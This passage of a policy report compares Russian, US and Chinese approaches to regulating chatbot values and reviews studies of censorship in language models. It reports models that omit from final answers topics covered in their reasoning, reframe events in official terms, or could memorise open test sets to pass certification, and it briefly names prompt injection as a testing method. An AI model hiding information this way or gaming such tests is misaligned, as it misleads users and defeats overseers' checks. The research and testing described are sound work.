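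| Final decision | The ministry, after the laboratory reports to the commission | The commission, after the ministry and the security agencies approve |

If developers could choose among laboratories, they would favor the lenient ones, which would give laboratories that depended on their fees a reason to be lenient. A single publicly funded institute avoids that problem and should apply one standard to everybody. But a developer who thinks the institute misjudged an answer may have no other body to turn to, and one mistaken reading of "justice" would affect every model in the register.

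The ministry calls the institute an independent testing laboratory, according to the trade publication Sostav. The institute is independent of the developers, but its independence from the government is more doubtful, since the government pays for the examinations and would appoint the institute by regulation.

In August, the plan was for examiners to use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model receives to make it break its own rules. A model can give approved answers to plain questions but contradict them when a user asks for a play in which a character says the opposite. If the final rules omit such tricks, the check will measure only how a model answers cooperative users.

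Under the August scheme, the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and FSTEC, the agency for technical and export control, would help write the criteria and separately examine the security of models for government systems. Under the November draft, the security agencies would have to approve each application for a status. It is unclear from the reports whether the agencies could reject a model over its answers or only over technical risks.

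### Yandex's proposed benchmark

The tasks for this check still have to be written. On 17 August the newspaper Kommersant reported that Yandex, which runs Russia's largest search engine and its own language models, had presented the government with a concept for a "national dataset". According to Sostav's summary, the dataset would be a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with reference answers that officials could use to compare models. A working group on AI regulation had discussed the idea on 13 August.

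Yandex gave a different account the same day. It told the state news agency RIA Novosti that it had attended a working meeting at the ministry with several other companies, where it presented neither a dataset concept nor a set of tests and only argued that the contents of any dataset should be open. CNews reported that Kommersant's account came from a source close to the ministry, and that a participant in the meeting confirmed it but stressed that the project was only a concept. The two accounts may describe the same remarks, which some could have understood as a concept and others as a contribution to the discussion. Under either account, Yandex had not presented a finished test in August.

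The main dispute at the meeting was over whether to keep the tests secret. The FSB wanted them closed so that developers could not tune their models to pass. Companies replied that they could not check their own models against a test they had never seen. As a compromise, participants proposed an open set of tasks for preparation and a closed set for the final examination, which would cover the same topics in different words.

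The compromise would also expose models that had only memorized the answers. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 95% of the open tasks and 75% of the closed ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, most of the gap probably comes from training on the open set. According to TV Rain, the November draft would have the tasks published, which is closer to the companies' position, but it may still allow unpublished versions.

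The August meeting did not settle who would control the test's content. The industry proposed a joint commission of officials, companies and experts. The commission would have more power over model behavior than the institute that runs the test, because answers are graded by comparison with reference answers, which the commission would control.

### Scoring historical memory

A mathematics benchmark needs one correct answer per question, but the specialists in Sostav's report pointed out that testing values requires expert criteria and a rubric, a list of features that earn or lose points. A column in Pskov News Feed, a regional news site, asked more bluntly what a wrong answer about historical memory would look like and how many points a chatbot would get for patriotism.

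The examiners must first decide what a value such as historical memory means in a conversation. A chatbot might show it by knowing what happened, by speaking respectfully of earlier generations, or by defending the state's account of the past. The examiners must then choose whether to ask about the value directly ("What is historical memory?") or to ask about a historical event. Answers to the direct question are easier to mark, but almost any model can give an acceptable one, whatever it says about actual history.

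As an invented example, suppose a test asks three models why the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in August 1939. Answer A mentions the secret protocol that divided eastern Europe and the earlier failure of talks with Britain and France, and concludes that the pact helped Germany start the war. Answer B mentions the failed talks but leaves out the protocol, and describes the pact as a step forced on the Soviet Union. The third model refuses to answer. One rubric awards up to four points for knowledge, and the other awards up to four for respect for the Soviet role.

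| Feature of the answer | Knowledge rubric | Respect rubric | Answer A | Answer B | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the secret protocol | 3 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Mentions the failed talks | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presents the pact as forced | 0 | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Assigns the Soviet Union no share of the blame | 0 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Total, knowledge rubric** | | | 4 | 1 | 0 |
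| **Total, respect rubric** | | | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Either rubric could be described as a measure of historical memory, yet they rank A and B in opposite orders. Under the respect rubric, the refusal also scores higher than the more informative answer because it blames nobody. That gives developers a reason to have their models avoid the subject. To prevent this, the examiners would need a separate rule for refusals, as China has, or would have to give them no points.

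Part of Answer A may also fall under the legal half of the check. A 2021 Russian law forbids publicly equating the aims and actions of the Soviet and Nazi leaderships in the Second World War. Examiners would have to decide whether the answer comes close enough to equating them to fail on legality, regardless of its score for historical memory.

If language models grade the answers, someone has to compare their grades with those people give the same answers and decide how much disagreement to accept. A model's training also affects how it grades. A grader built on a Chinese or American open-weight model might favor answers like its own, including ones that reflect the foreign values the check is meant to find.

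Finally, the scores for different values have to be combined into one decision. An average would let a model offset poor marks on historical memory with good marks on mercy, while with a minimum for each value, a model could fail because of a few badly written questions. Experts quoted in August asked for a single set of test prompts, requirements for reproducible results, and rules on retesting after an update. Retesting rules would affect every commercial model, because developers update their models often and a certificate for the March version is weak evidence about the version people use in June.

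### Foreign values and foreign models

Putin made the most direct argument for the check in remarks that TV Rain reported in November. He said that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly suggests them to people, and that Russia should therefore control the safety, quality and behavior of its own foundation models to keep such values from influencing society.

The first half of this argument has some support. In the Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues, training text alone changed the model's political answers, and a user could not have noticed the cause. But that text came from state-controlled media, so the result is as good a reason to worry about a government's influence on chatbots as about a foreign country's. It also doesn't establish whose values a chatbot should reflect. Russians disagree with each other about religion, family and the Soviet past, so a reference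 answer written in Moscow may not reflect the values of many people who receive it.

The sharpest criticism in Russia came from APN, a Russian political commentary site that accepts the idea of traditional values but objects to how AI would be tested for them. Its August editorial called the country's handling of AI a farce. It objected to a reported FSB plan, which it traced to a Telegram channel, to write and run the tests in secret. APN argued that the FSB may apply criteria set by others but has no authority to decide what the traditional values are, and that secret criteria would violate the constitution. It wanted the Academy of Sciences, the education ministry, the traditional religions and other civilian bodies to define the values in public. The November drafts partly meet this demand by having an academy institute run the examination and by publishing the tasks, though the security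 agencies keep their role in granting a status.

APN also argued that the law protects a duopoly of Yandex and Sber, the state-controlled bank that makes the GigaChat models. The Duma's decisions give this argument some support. Deputies rejected both a simpler route to national status for small and medium-sized businesses and a proposal for state computing infrastructure to train such models. Free examinations save small developers some money, but data centers and training remain expensive.

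APN's most damaging claim, which it attributed to unnamed specialists, was that neither company had trained its model from scratch. APN wrote that Yandex's model was a retrained "ChatGPT-mini" and Sber's a retrained Qwen, but gave no technical evidence. The claim about Yandex can hardly be right as worded, because OpenAI has not published the parameters of its ChatGPT models for others to retrain. A company could, however, train its own model on ChatGPT's answers.

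Yandex said in 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the parameters of a Qwen model but had trained the smaller Lite version from scratch. Sber described its open-weight GigaChat-20B-A3B as a model trained from scratch for Russian. APN's general suspicion therefore has a basis in at least one leading Russian model, but APN seems to have linked Qwen to the wrong company. The companies' statements concern older models and do not establish what the late-2026 versions are based on.

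A foreign base would not disqualify a model, since national status expressly permits one, but it does make Putin's argument harder to apply. APN probably goes too far in claiming that retraining cannot remove a model's original tendencies and only makes them harder for users to reach, since engineers have retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions its makers had blocked. But a check built from known questions can't distinguish a model whose tendencies have changed from one that has learned the expected replies. Russia's largest developers already block forbidden requests and screen answers, and the ministry plans to build on their methods, so the first certificates may go to models that answer much as they did before.

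## United States rules on ideological neutrality

The United States has no official list of values for chatbots, and its government presents its rules as removing values from them. Under a presidential order of July 2025, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, proposed treating undisclosed ideological steering of any company's chatbot as deception. The purchasing rule is in force, but the FTC's is still a proposal.

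### The order on "woke AI"

The purchasing rule began with *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July. Its main target is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to improve the representation and treatment of disadvantaged groups. The order defines DEI to include ideas such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, as well as the suppression of facts about race or sex.

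The order gives three examples without naming the products. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders when users asked for pictures of them. This description fits Google's Gemini, which stopped making pictures of people for a time in 2024 after complaints. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for other groups. A third answered that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

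Federal agencies may buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

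That exception lets vendors partly substitute openness for neutrality. A vendor can be open about its model's ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. Officials should avoid demanding the model's parameters where practicable. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't correct the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

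### What vendors must disclose

The White House budget office, OMB, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December 2025 to tell agencies how to apply the order's principles, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memo repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI" from the second. It covers every language model an agency buys, regardless of use. It exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those too. It also exempts models that agencies obtain under a free open-source license, but agencies should still check these before use.

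Agencies must request some documents from every vendor and can ask for more when they think a particular use calls for it.

| Always | If the agency wants more |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Training steps that affect factual accuracy |
| Model, system or data card, a summary that often covers training, known risks and test scores | System prompts, especially on uncertain or contested questions |
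| User guides or tutorials | Types of output that filters restrict |
| A way for users to report answers that violate the principles | Methods and results of the vendor's bias tests |
| | Training done outside the United States, and where |
| | Changes made to comply with any government other than the US federal government |
| | Changes by a reseller or other intermediary |

Unlike China's standard, the memo sets no pass mark. The one bias test it mentions uses prompt pairs, which are matching requests from opposite political sides. A tester might ask for a speech in favor of a higher minimum wage and then for one against it. If the model refuses only one, the tester has evidence of bias without deciding who is right about wages.

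The question about other governments' rules could affect fragmentation. A company that has retrained its model to meet Chinese requirements or a Colorado law may have to tell a federal agency. The memo doesn't forbid such changes, but a vendor that uses one model everywhere would have to explain them to an agency that is suspicious of them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. In instructions dated 8 May, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote that agencies must enforce the two principles when they buy language models.

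### From "ensure" to "reasonable efforts"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* compares the clause's March and June drafts, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes the final text.

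| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Make commercial efforts to ensure" compliance with the principles | "Ensure" compliance | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively |
| Ideology | No manipulation in favor of ideological dogmas, with DEI as an example | Same, without the example | No express ban |
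| Government's power to suspend use | For noncompliance | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | "At any time" |

Many contractors couldn't meet a requirement in the June draft because they sell the government products built on someone else's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, objected that these companies cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, a data analysis company that offers other developers' models on its platform, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) counts more than 75 comments on the draft.

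GSA then removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who welcomed the changes and thought they reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually.

The clause keeps a weaker form of the truth-seeking principle. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The neutrality principle remains mainly in the government's powers. Officials may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". Contractors must also hand over documents and testing methods related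 to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists them.

A contractor can therefore comply with the clause and still have its model suspended, because suspension no longer depends on a performance problem. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that the shorter text leaves less opportunity for "political weaponization" but still gives an official some room to pressure a vendor. That seems right, since the strict duty in the June draft would have put almost every vendor in breach at some point, while the final clause relies more on the restraint of the officials who run the tests.

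The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, a change to purchasing rules that an agency can apply before formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies where a language model handles government data and is a material feature of what the government buys. It does not cover AI that contractors use only internally. The July 2025 order and M-26-04 still apply, so an agency can write the full principles into its own contracts.

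### The FTC's theory of deception

A second executive order, signed the same day as M-26-04, directed the FTC to explain how consumer law applies when states require companies to alter their models' truthful output. The FTC responded on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, by asking for comments on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

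The FTC's proposed policy statement concerns "steering", which means making a model pursue aims that its users did not request and would not expect. Ordinary mistakes don't count as steering. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, it doesn't matter whether a company steers a model to obey a state law, respond to public pressure or follow its own policy preferences.

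The FTC's argument starts with advertising. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the agency claims that AI companies have for years told customers, openly or by implication, that their products try to give the best answer they can. The FTC cites xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". In a joint comment, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) reply that these are different promises. "Safe" suggests that a company will sometimes put something ahead of frankness. This is a good objection to assuming that customers expect the same thing from every AI company, but it wouldn't help a company that advertised unfiltered answers and secretly filtered them.

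The FTC next argues that customers believe the advertising and "have no basis to believe" that a chatbot serves a hidden ideological aim. The three groups object that the proposal offers no survey or complaint data to support this, and *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) finds no deceived consumer in it. The FTC could run a survey, but the results might not help its case, because after the public rows over Gemini's pictures and Grok's praise of Hitler, many users probably know that developers shape the answers.

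A misleading claim also has to be material, meaning likely to affect what customers choose or do. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, points out that the FTC must show a material claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers, but need not find anyone who was actually fooled. Whether a claim is material could differ between buyers of the same chatbot. A school choosing a chatbot to tutor history would care a great deal about how it describes slavery, while someone who uses it to repair spreadsheets may not.

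The argument then depends on there being an accurate answer that steering moves the model away from. This is its weakest part, because post-training always involves choices about which answers are better. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) criticizes the proposal for misunderstanding this. A model also isn't neutral just because nobody has corrected it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) objects that training data already contain bias, and *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the consumer law group NCLC, rejects the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

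An employer's model trained on past hiring decisions might score women lower than equally qualified men. A developer who corrects the scores makes them worse at predicting whom the employer would have hired but probably better at measuring who can do the job. Whether the correction counts as "suppressing accuracy" depends on what the model is for. The FTC has a stronger case when a model misstates plain facts. If a developer trained a model to misstate published crime figures, anyone could check its answer against the figures, even though the model had no neutral starting point.

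Steering is deceptive only if users don't know about it, so a company could avoid liability by disclosing it. The notice would have to be prominent, and more so the further the model departs from what users expect. The three groups object that the FTC doesn't specify what the notice should say or when it would be sufficient. A company would also have to announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, which it may sincerely deny. The groups suggest publishing system prompts instead, since those already exist and don't require a company to condemn itself. In a 2026 study by Anna Neumann and colleagues, which the joint comment cites, 89% of participants wanted at least some openness about system prompts.

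Finally, the FTC argues that federal law overrides any state law that requires deceptive steering, and gives Colorado's law on AI discrimination as an example. But Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed and rewritten that law to tie it to existing civil rights laws. According to the joint comment, the FTC identifies no state law that requires companies to deceive anyone. In any case, a policy statement cannot override state law, because it only announces how an agency reads a statute, and courts can disagree with that reading.

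The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, agreed in its comment, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue. But it thought a focus on companies' own manipulation was too narrow.

Comments on the proposed policy statement closed on 31 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), a technology rule tracker's entry, lists the proposal as still in consultation, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. The proposal may already be influencing companies. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's note, calls a policy statement the least binding form of agency guidance but advises clients to review their AI tools and disclosures.

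### The state as buyer and as regulator

The First Amendment bars the government from restricting speech, but it leaves the government wide freedom over what it buys. When an agency puts a chatbot on its website, the chatbot's answers are the agency's own speech, so the agency can reject a model that lectures taxpayers. Even the three groups that want the FTC to drop its proposal accept that the July 2025 order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

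The government's freedom to set conditions as a buyer also has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require organizations that received federal money for fighting AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the requirement would govern their speech outside the funded program. A model developer might raise a similar objection. The order concerns how a model is developed, and many companies sell the same model to everyone, so a condition on its training could determine what private customers read. The objection is much weaker if the company can easily use a system prompt to adjust a separate version for the government.

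The government must meet a much stricter standard when it acts as a regulator. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the way social media platforms select and arrange posts as expression, and held that it is not the government's job to decide "the right balance of private expression". In 2011 the Court had given video games full First Amendment protection, even though their content depends on what players do. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that developers make comparable choices when they train and instruct a model, and that users have their own right to receive the results. The American Civil Liberties Union (2026) also treats making and using AI as expression.

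The joint comment compares the policy to a hypothetical one for newspapers, in which an agency declares that readers expect the truth and requires any paper with an undisclosed slant to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. Few Americans would call that consumer protection. But the comparison doesn't fit specific false claims about a product, which the FTC already acts against. It has brought cases over the advertised accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text and over a chatbot marketed as a substitute for a lawyer. The new proposal goes further because it would apply to a product's answers as well as its advertisements.

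Courts are especially suspicious of rules that target one side of a debate. In its draft, the FTC warns about developers who correct "historical injustices" in the facts or pursue "so-called 'equity'". The three groups see this as evidence that the FTC objects to a particular viewpoint. They add that a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety.

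The statement could affect chatbot answers despite its weak legal status. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent booksellers lists of objectionable books. The commission itself could not punish anyone, but its threats suppressed sales. A company facing an unclear FTC standard might likewise drop lawful answers to avoid an investigation.

The government's best reply is that courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that handing decisions to AI might weaken their connection to human expression. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against the companion service Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But the FTC's proposal concerns developers' deliberate choices, which have the strongest connection to human expression. If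 the FTC adopted the draft unchanged and tried to enforce it against a chatbot's political answers, it would probably lose.

### Whether neutrality is a value

The administration argues that developers had already put their values into chatbots and that it only wants those values removed. Its rules don't require a chatbot to praise the government or uphold a national doctrine, and users can still ask for a socialist or a conservative argument. On this view, neutrality protects users from other people's values, including the government's.

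Critics reply that someone has to decide what counts as neutral. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told Will that testing models for bias makes sense but that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". An official could use the phrase to exclude a vendor for any content the government dislikes.

The order's examples partly support each side. Anyone can check pictures of the American founders against the historical record. The model that celebrated every group except white people was inconsistent, and a tester can see that without holding any view about race. But no fact can settle whether someone should misgender a person to prevent a nuclear war. Most people would surely do it, but that is a moral judgment, and the order takes a side by treating the opposite answer as ideological.

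The order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, can also conflict. If one party denies that human activity causes most global warming, a model that gives both parties equal space looks neutral but is less truthful than one that follows the evidence. Similarly, the order counts unconscious bias as part of DEI, but psychologists study it and disagree about its effects. A chatbot that accurately described their experiments might satisfy the first principle and appear to violate the second.

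The July 2025 order is a value requirement, though a lighter one than China's or Russia's. It requires answers to fit the values of truth and neutrality, and it singles out certain ideas as violations. M-26-04 is closer to a transparency rule because it mostly deals with collecting documents. The final GSA clause is mainly an accuracy rule, but it could work as a value requirement if officials test for "unsolicited ideological content" with questions that reflect one side's complaints.

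### Weaker than a license

An American company that ignores the purchasing rules loses federal business but can sell the same chatbot to everyone else. A company that ignored China's rules could not offer its chatbot to the public there at all. Under the GSA clause, if the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor owes the cost of removing the model, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The FTC's proposal would cover many more companies, but they could leave their chatbots' answers unchanged if they disclosed their aims clearly enough.

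The loss of federal business can still be a serious threat. Early in 2026, all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Department of Defense over permitted uses of its model (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). The dispute wasn't about ideological answers, but it gave other vendors a reason to avoid displeasing the government, perhaps even in the versions of their models they sell to the public.

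The rules are also easy to undo or redirect. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and GSA can rescind its clause. A new president could revoke the order, or keep the tests and change which ideas count as dogma.

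## What tests show about state influence on chatbot answers

Most experiments on state influence concern China. Russia's check has not started, and the American contract clause is probably too new to show an effect. Most of the Chinese models tested treat political requests about China differently from the same requests about other places, but the experiments don't establish that Chinese law is the cause, and some American models show a weaker version of the same pattern.

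### Changing only the country

The clearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who wrote 72 political requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen. The requests covered 18 policies, such as a pension reform and new rules on online speech. Half asked for help organizing other people, such as for a petition or a one-day strike, and half asked for help with research or writing that the citizen would do alone. Half of the 72 requests supported the government and half opposed it. All the activities were peaceful and lawful.

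Each request had three versions that differed only in the cities and the name of the government. One was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. The pension request, for example, named Chengdu and Xi'an, Paris and Toulouse, or the fictional Ashford and Northgate. Liu and colleagues sent the requests in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small open-weight models, one from each country. The table gives the share of requests that the models refused.

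| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Counting refusals can't separate political sensitivity from general caution. Liu and colleagues tried to separate them by matching 58 requests for help with political harms, such as rigging an election, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produced a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini.

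When only the country changes, each model's answers about China can be compared with its own answers about other countries. A model that avoided politics in general would also refuse the version about France, and one that refused whenever a place was named would also refuse the one about an invented country. The Chinese models refused about a quarter of each, so general caution explains some of their refusals about China, but well under half.

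The Chinese models also refused requests to organize more often (59.7%) than requests to write or research alone (32.6%). They refused 53.7% of requests to organize even when the organizers supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors more consistently removed posts that could bring people together than posts that criticized officials. Organizing by itself was not the main trigger, since it raised refusals by only 8 percentage points for non-political activities such as a charity book drive.

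When the requests were in Chinese, the gap in refusals between the China and foreign versions shrank from about 62 points to about 20. This was partly because the models deflected more often, in 23% of answers to political requests compared with 2% in English. For example, they sent users to official channels or gave help so qualified that it was of little use. Counting deflections as refusals widens the gap, but it remains smaller than in English. The Chinese-language figures are preliminary because they rest on two AI reviewers whose disagreements were still unresolved.

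The American results are harder to connect to Chinese law because none of the companies behind these models offers its chatbot to the public in mainland China. The published rates imply that nearly all of these models' refusals about China concerned organizing. The models refused about 45% of requests to organize there and about 1% of requests to write or research alone. The refusals may be meant to protect users who could go to prison for organizing a protest there, though the experiment can't confirm this.

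### Refusals, false answers and omissions

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared four Chinese models with five from OpenAI and Meta, using versions from 2023 and 2025. The 145 questions about Chinese politics came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media. Pan and Xu asked each model every question 100 times in Chinese and, except for Baidu's Ernie Bot, in English too.

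When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the other five models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

Pan and Xu rated 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' answers as completely inaccurate, meaning that they failed to convey the key facts, compared with 6% to 10% of answers from the other models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Such an error could come from deliberate training, or from a model generating details about a person its training text hardly mentions. The two ranges also overlap, which is another reason not to read every false answer as censorship.

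Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects people in China can discuss or look up, to check whether the Chinese models were simply less capable or more prone to refuse questions in general. The difference in refusals between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on these questions, but it didn't disappear. Restrictions can also affect ordinary subjects. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription nearby praises Mao Zedong.

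Some models avoid a subject without refusing or stating anything false. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can check whether the answer leaves out anything in the reasoning. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) ran this check in early 2025 for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives censored Chinese articles, and on 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the Maui wildfires.

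Of the 646 requests, 12 (about 2%) produced an error message or a blank reply. In another 72 (about 11%), the model's reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of its keywords. Counting only error messages and blank replies would therefore have missed six in seven of these cases. Neither outcome occurred with the 20 comparison topics. The affected topics mostly involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

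Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and treated the reply as the answer R1 should have produced. R1's real answers used words such as "transparency" and "oversight" less often than these replies did. On general topics, they used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, and both words are frequent in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. This part of the study is less convincing because the words R1 used less often also included "suggestion", "improve" and "objective", which a model would use if it treated the reasoning as a draft to review. "Innovation" is also common in business writing.

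### Language and reframing

Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in English and in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, reported the results in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, didn't evade the question and used none of the listed phrases associated with Beijing's position. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with one side of the dispute over Taiwan's status.

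Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini, passed all ten questions in both Chinese and English. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 passed none in either language. The other four Chinese models passed between one and six, but Mistral Large 3, a French model, passed only four in Chinese and three in English, so a low score does not prove that Chinese regulation caused it.

The language results are weaker than Ko suggests. Ko reports language bias in 15 models, but the published scores differ between languages for only 12 of them, usually by one or two questions. The largest difference was for DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko gives this difference a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the test used is only approximate for so few questions, and an exact calculation gives 0.125. Ko suspects that Chinese developers tuned their models'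 English answers as propaganda for foreign readers but calls the idea speculative. Ten questions are too few to support it, and one of the Chinese models, MiniMax M2, did slightly better in English.

A much larger test found a clear effect of language. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied nine open-weight models that can read images, seven of them Chinese. They collected 21,708 answers, half in each language, about subjects such as Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the 1989 protests. Most questions came with a picture, and some only named the subject.

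Yang and colleagues counted refusals separately from reframing, in which a model stays on the subject but presents it in the government's terms. One reframed answer described a column of tanks on a Beijing avenue as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training center. A search for typical refusal phrases would have caught only 4.6% of the reframed answers.

Models reframed 16.0% of answers in Chinese and 5.9% in English, and every model reframed more often in Chinese. For the two non-Chinese models, the rate was 1.6% in English and 6.4% in Chinese. Models reframed 36.5% of answers when the question only named the subject but 9.8% when it included a picture of the subject, perhaps because a model can describe what a picture shows without mentioning the event.

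Claude Opus 4.7, the main judge, found that Chinese models reframed in 12.9% of answers overall, compared with 4.0% for non-Chinese models, a ratio of about 3.2 to 1. GPT-5.5 and a group of human experts each found a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. With only two non-Chinese models in the test, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experts often disagreed about what counted as reframing. Yang and colleagues found that both AI judges missed more than half of the answers that a majority of experts considered reframed, so the true rates are probably higher.

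The most striking result concerns four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Version | Refused | Reframed | Typical answer length (Chinese and English, in characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Reframing rose about sevenfold while refusals fell by half. This is arguably worse for users, since they can see from a refusal that something is missing. However, the trend comes from a single company, and the versions also differ in size and design. Longer answers may explain part of the rise, because they give a judge more sentences in which to find the official view. Length is unlikely to explain all of it, since reframing kept rising between the last two versions while answers became slightly shorter.

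### Differences between Chinese models

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nineteen models, when asked in English, would write social media posts promoting 50 true claims critical of China, including that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. For comparison, it also used 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. A model counted as complying if its post kept the claim intact or strengthened it. The table shows the share of requests that some of the models complied with.

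| Model | Developer | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70% | 83% |

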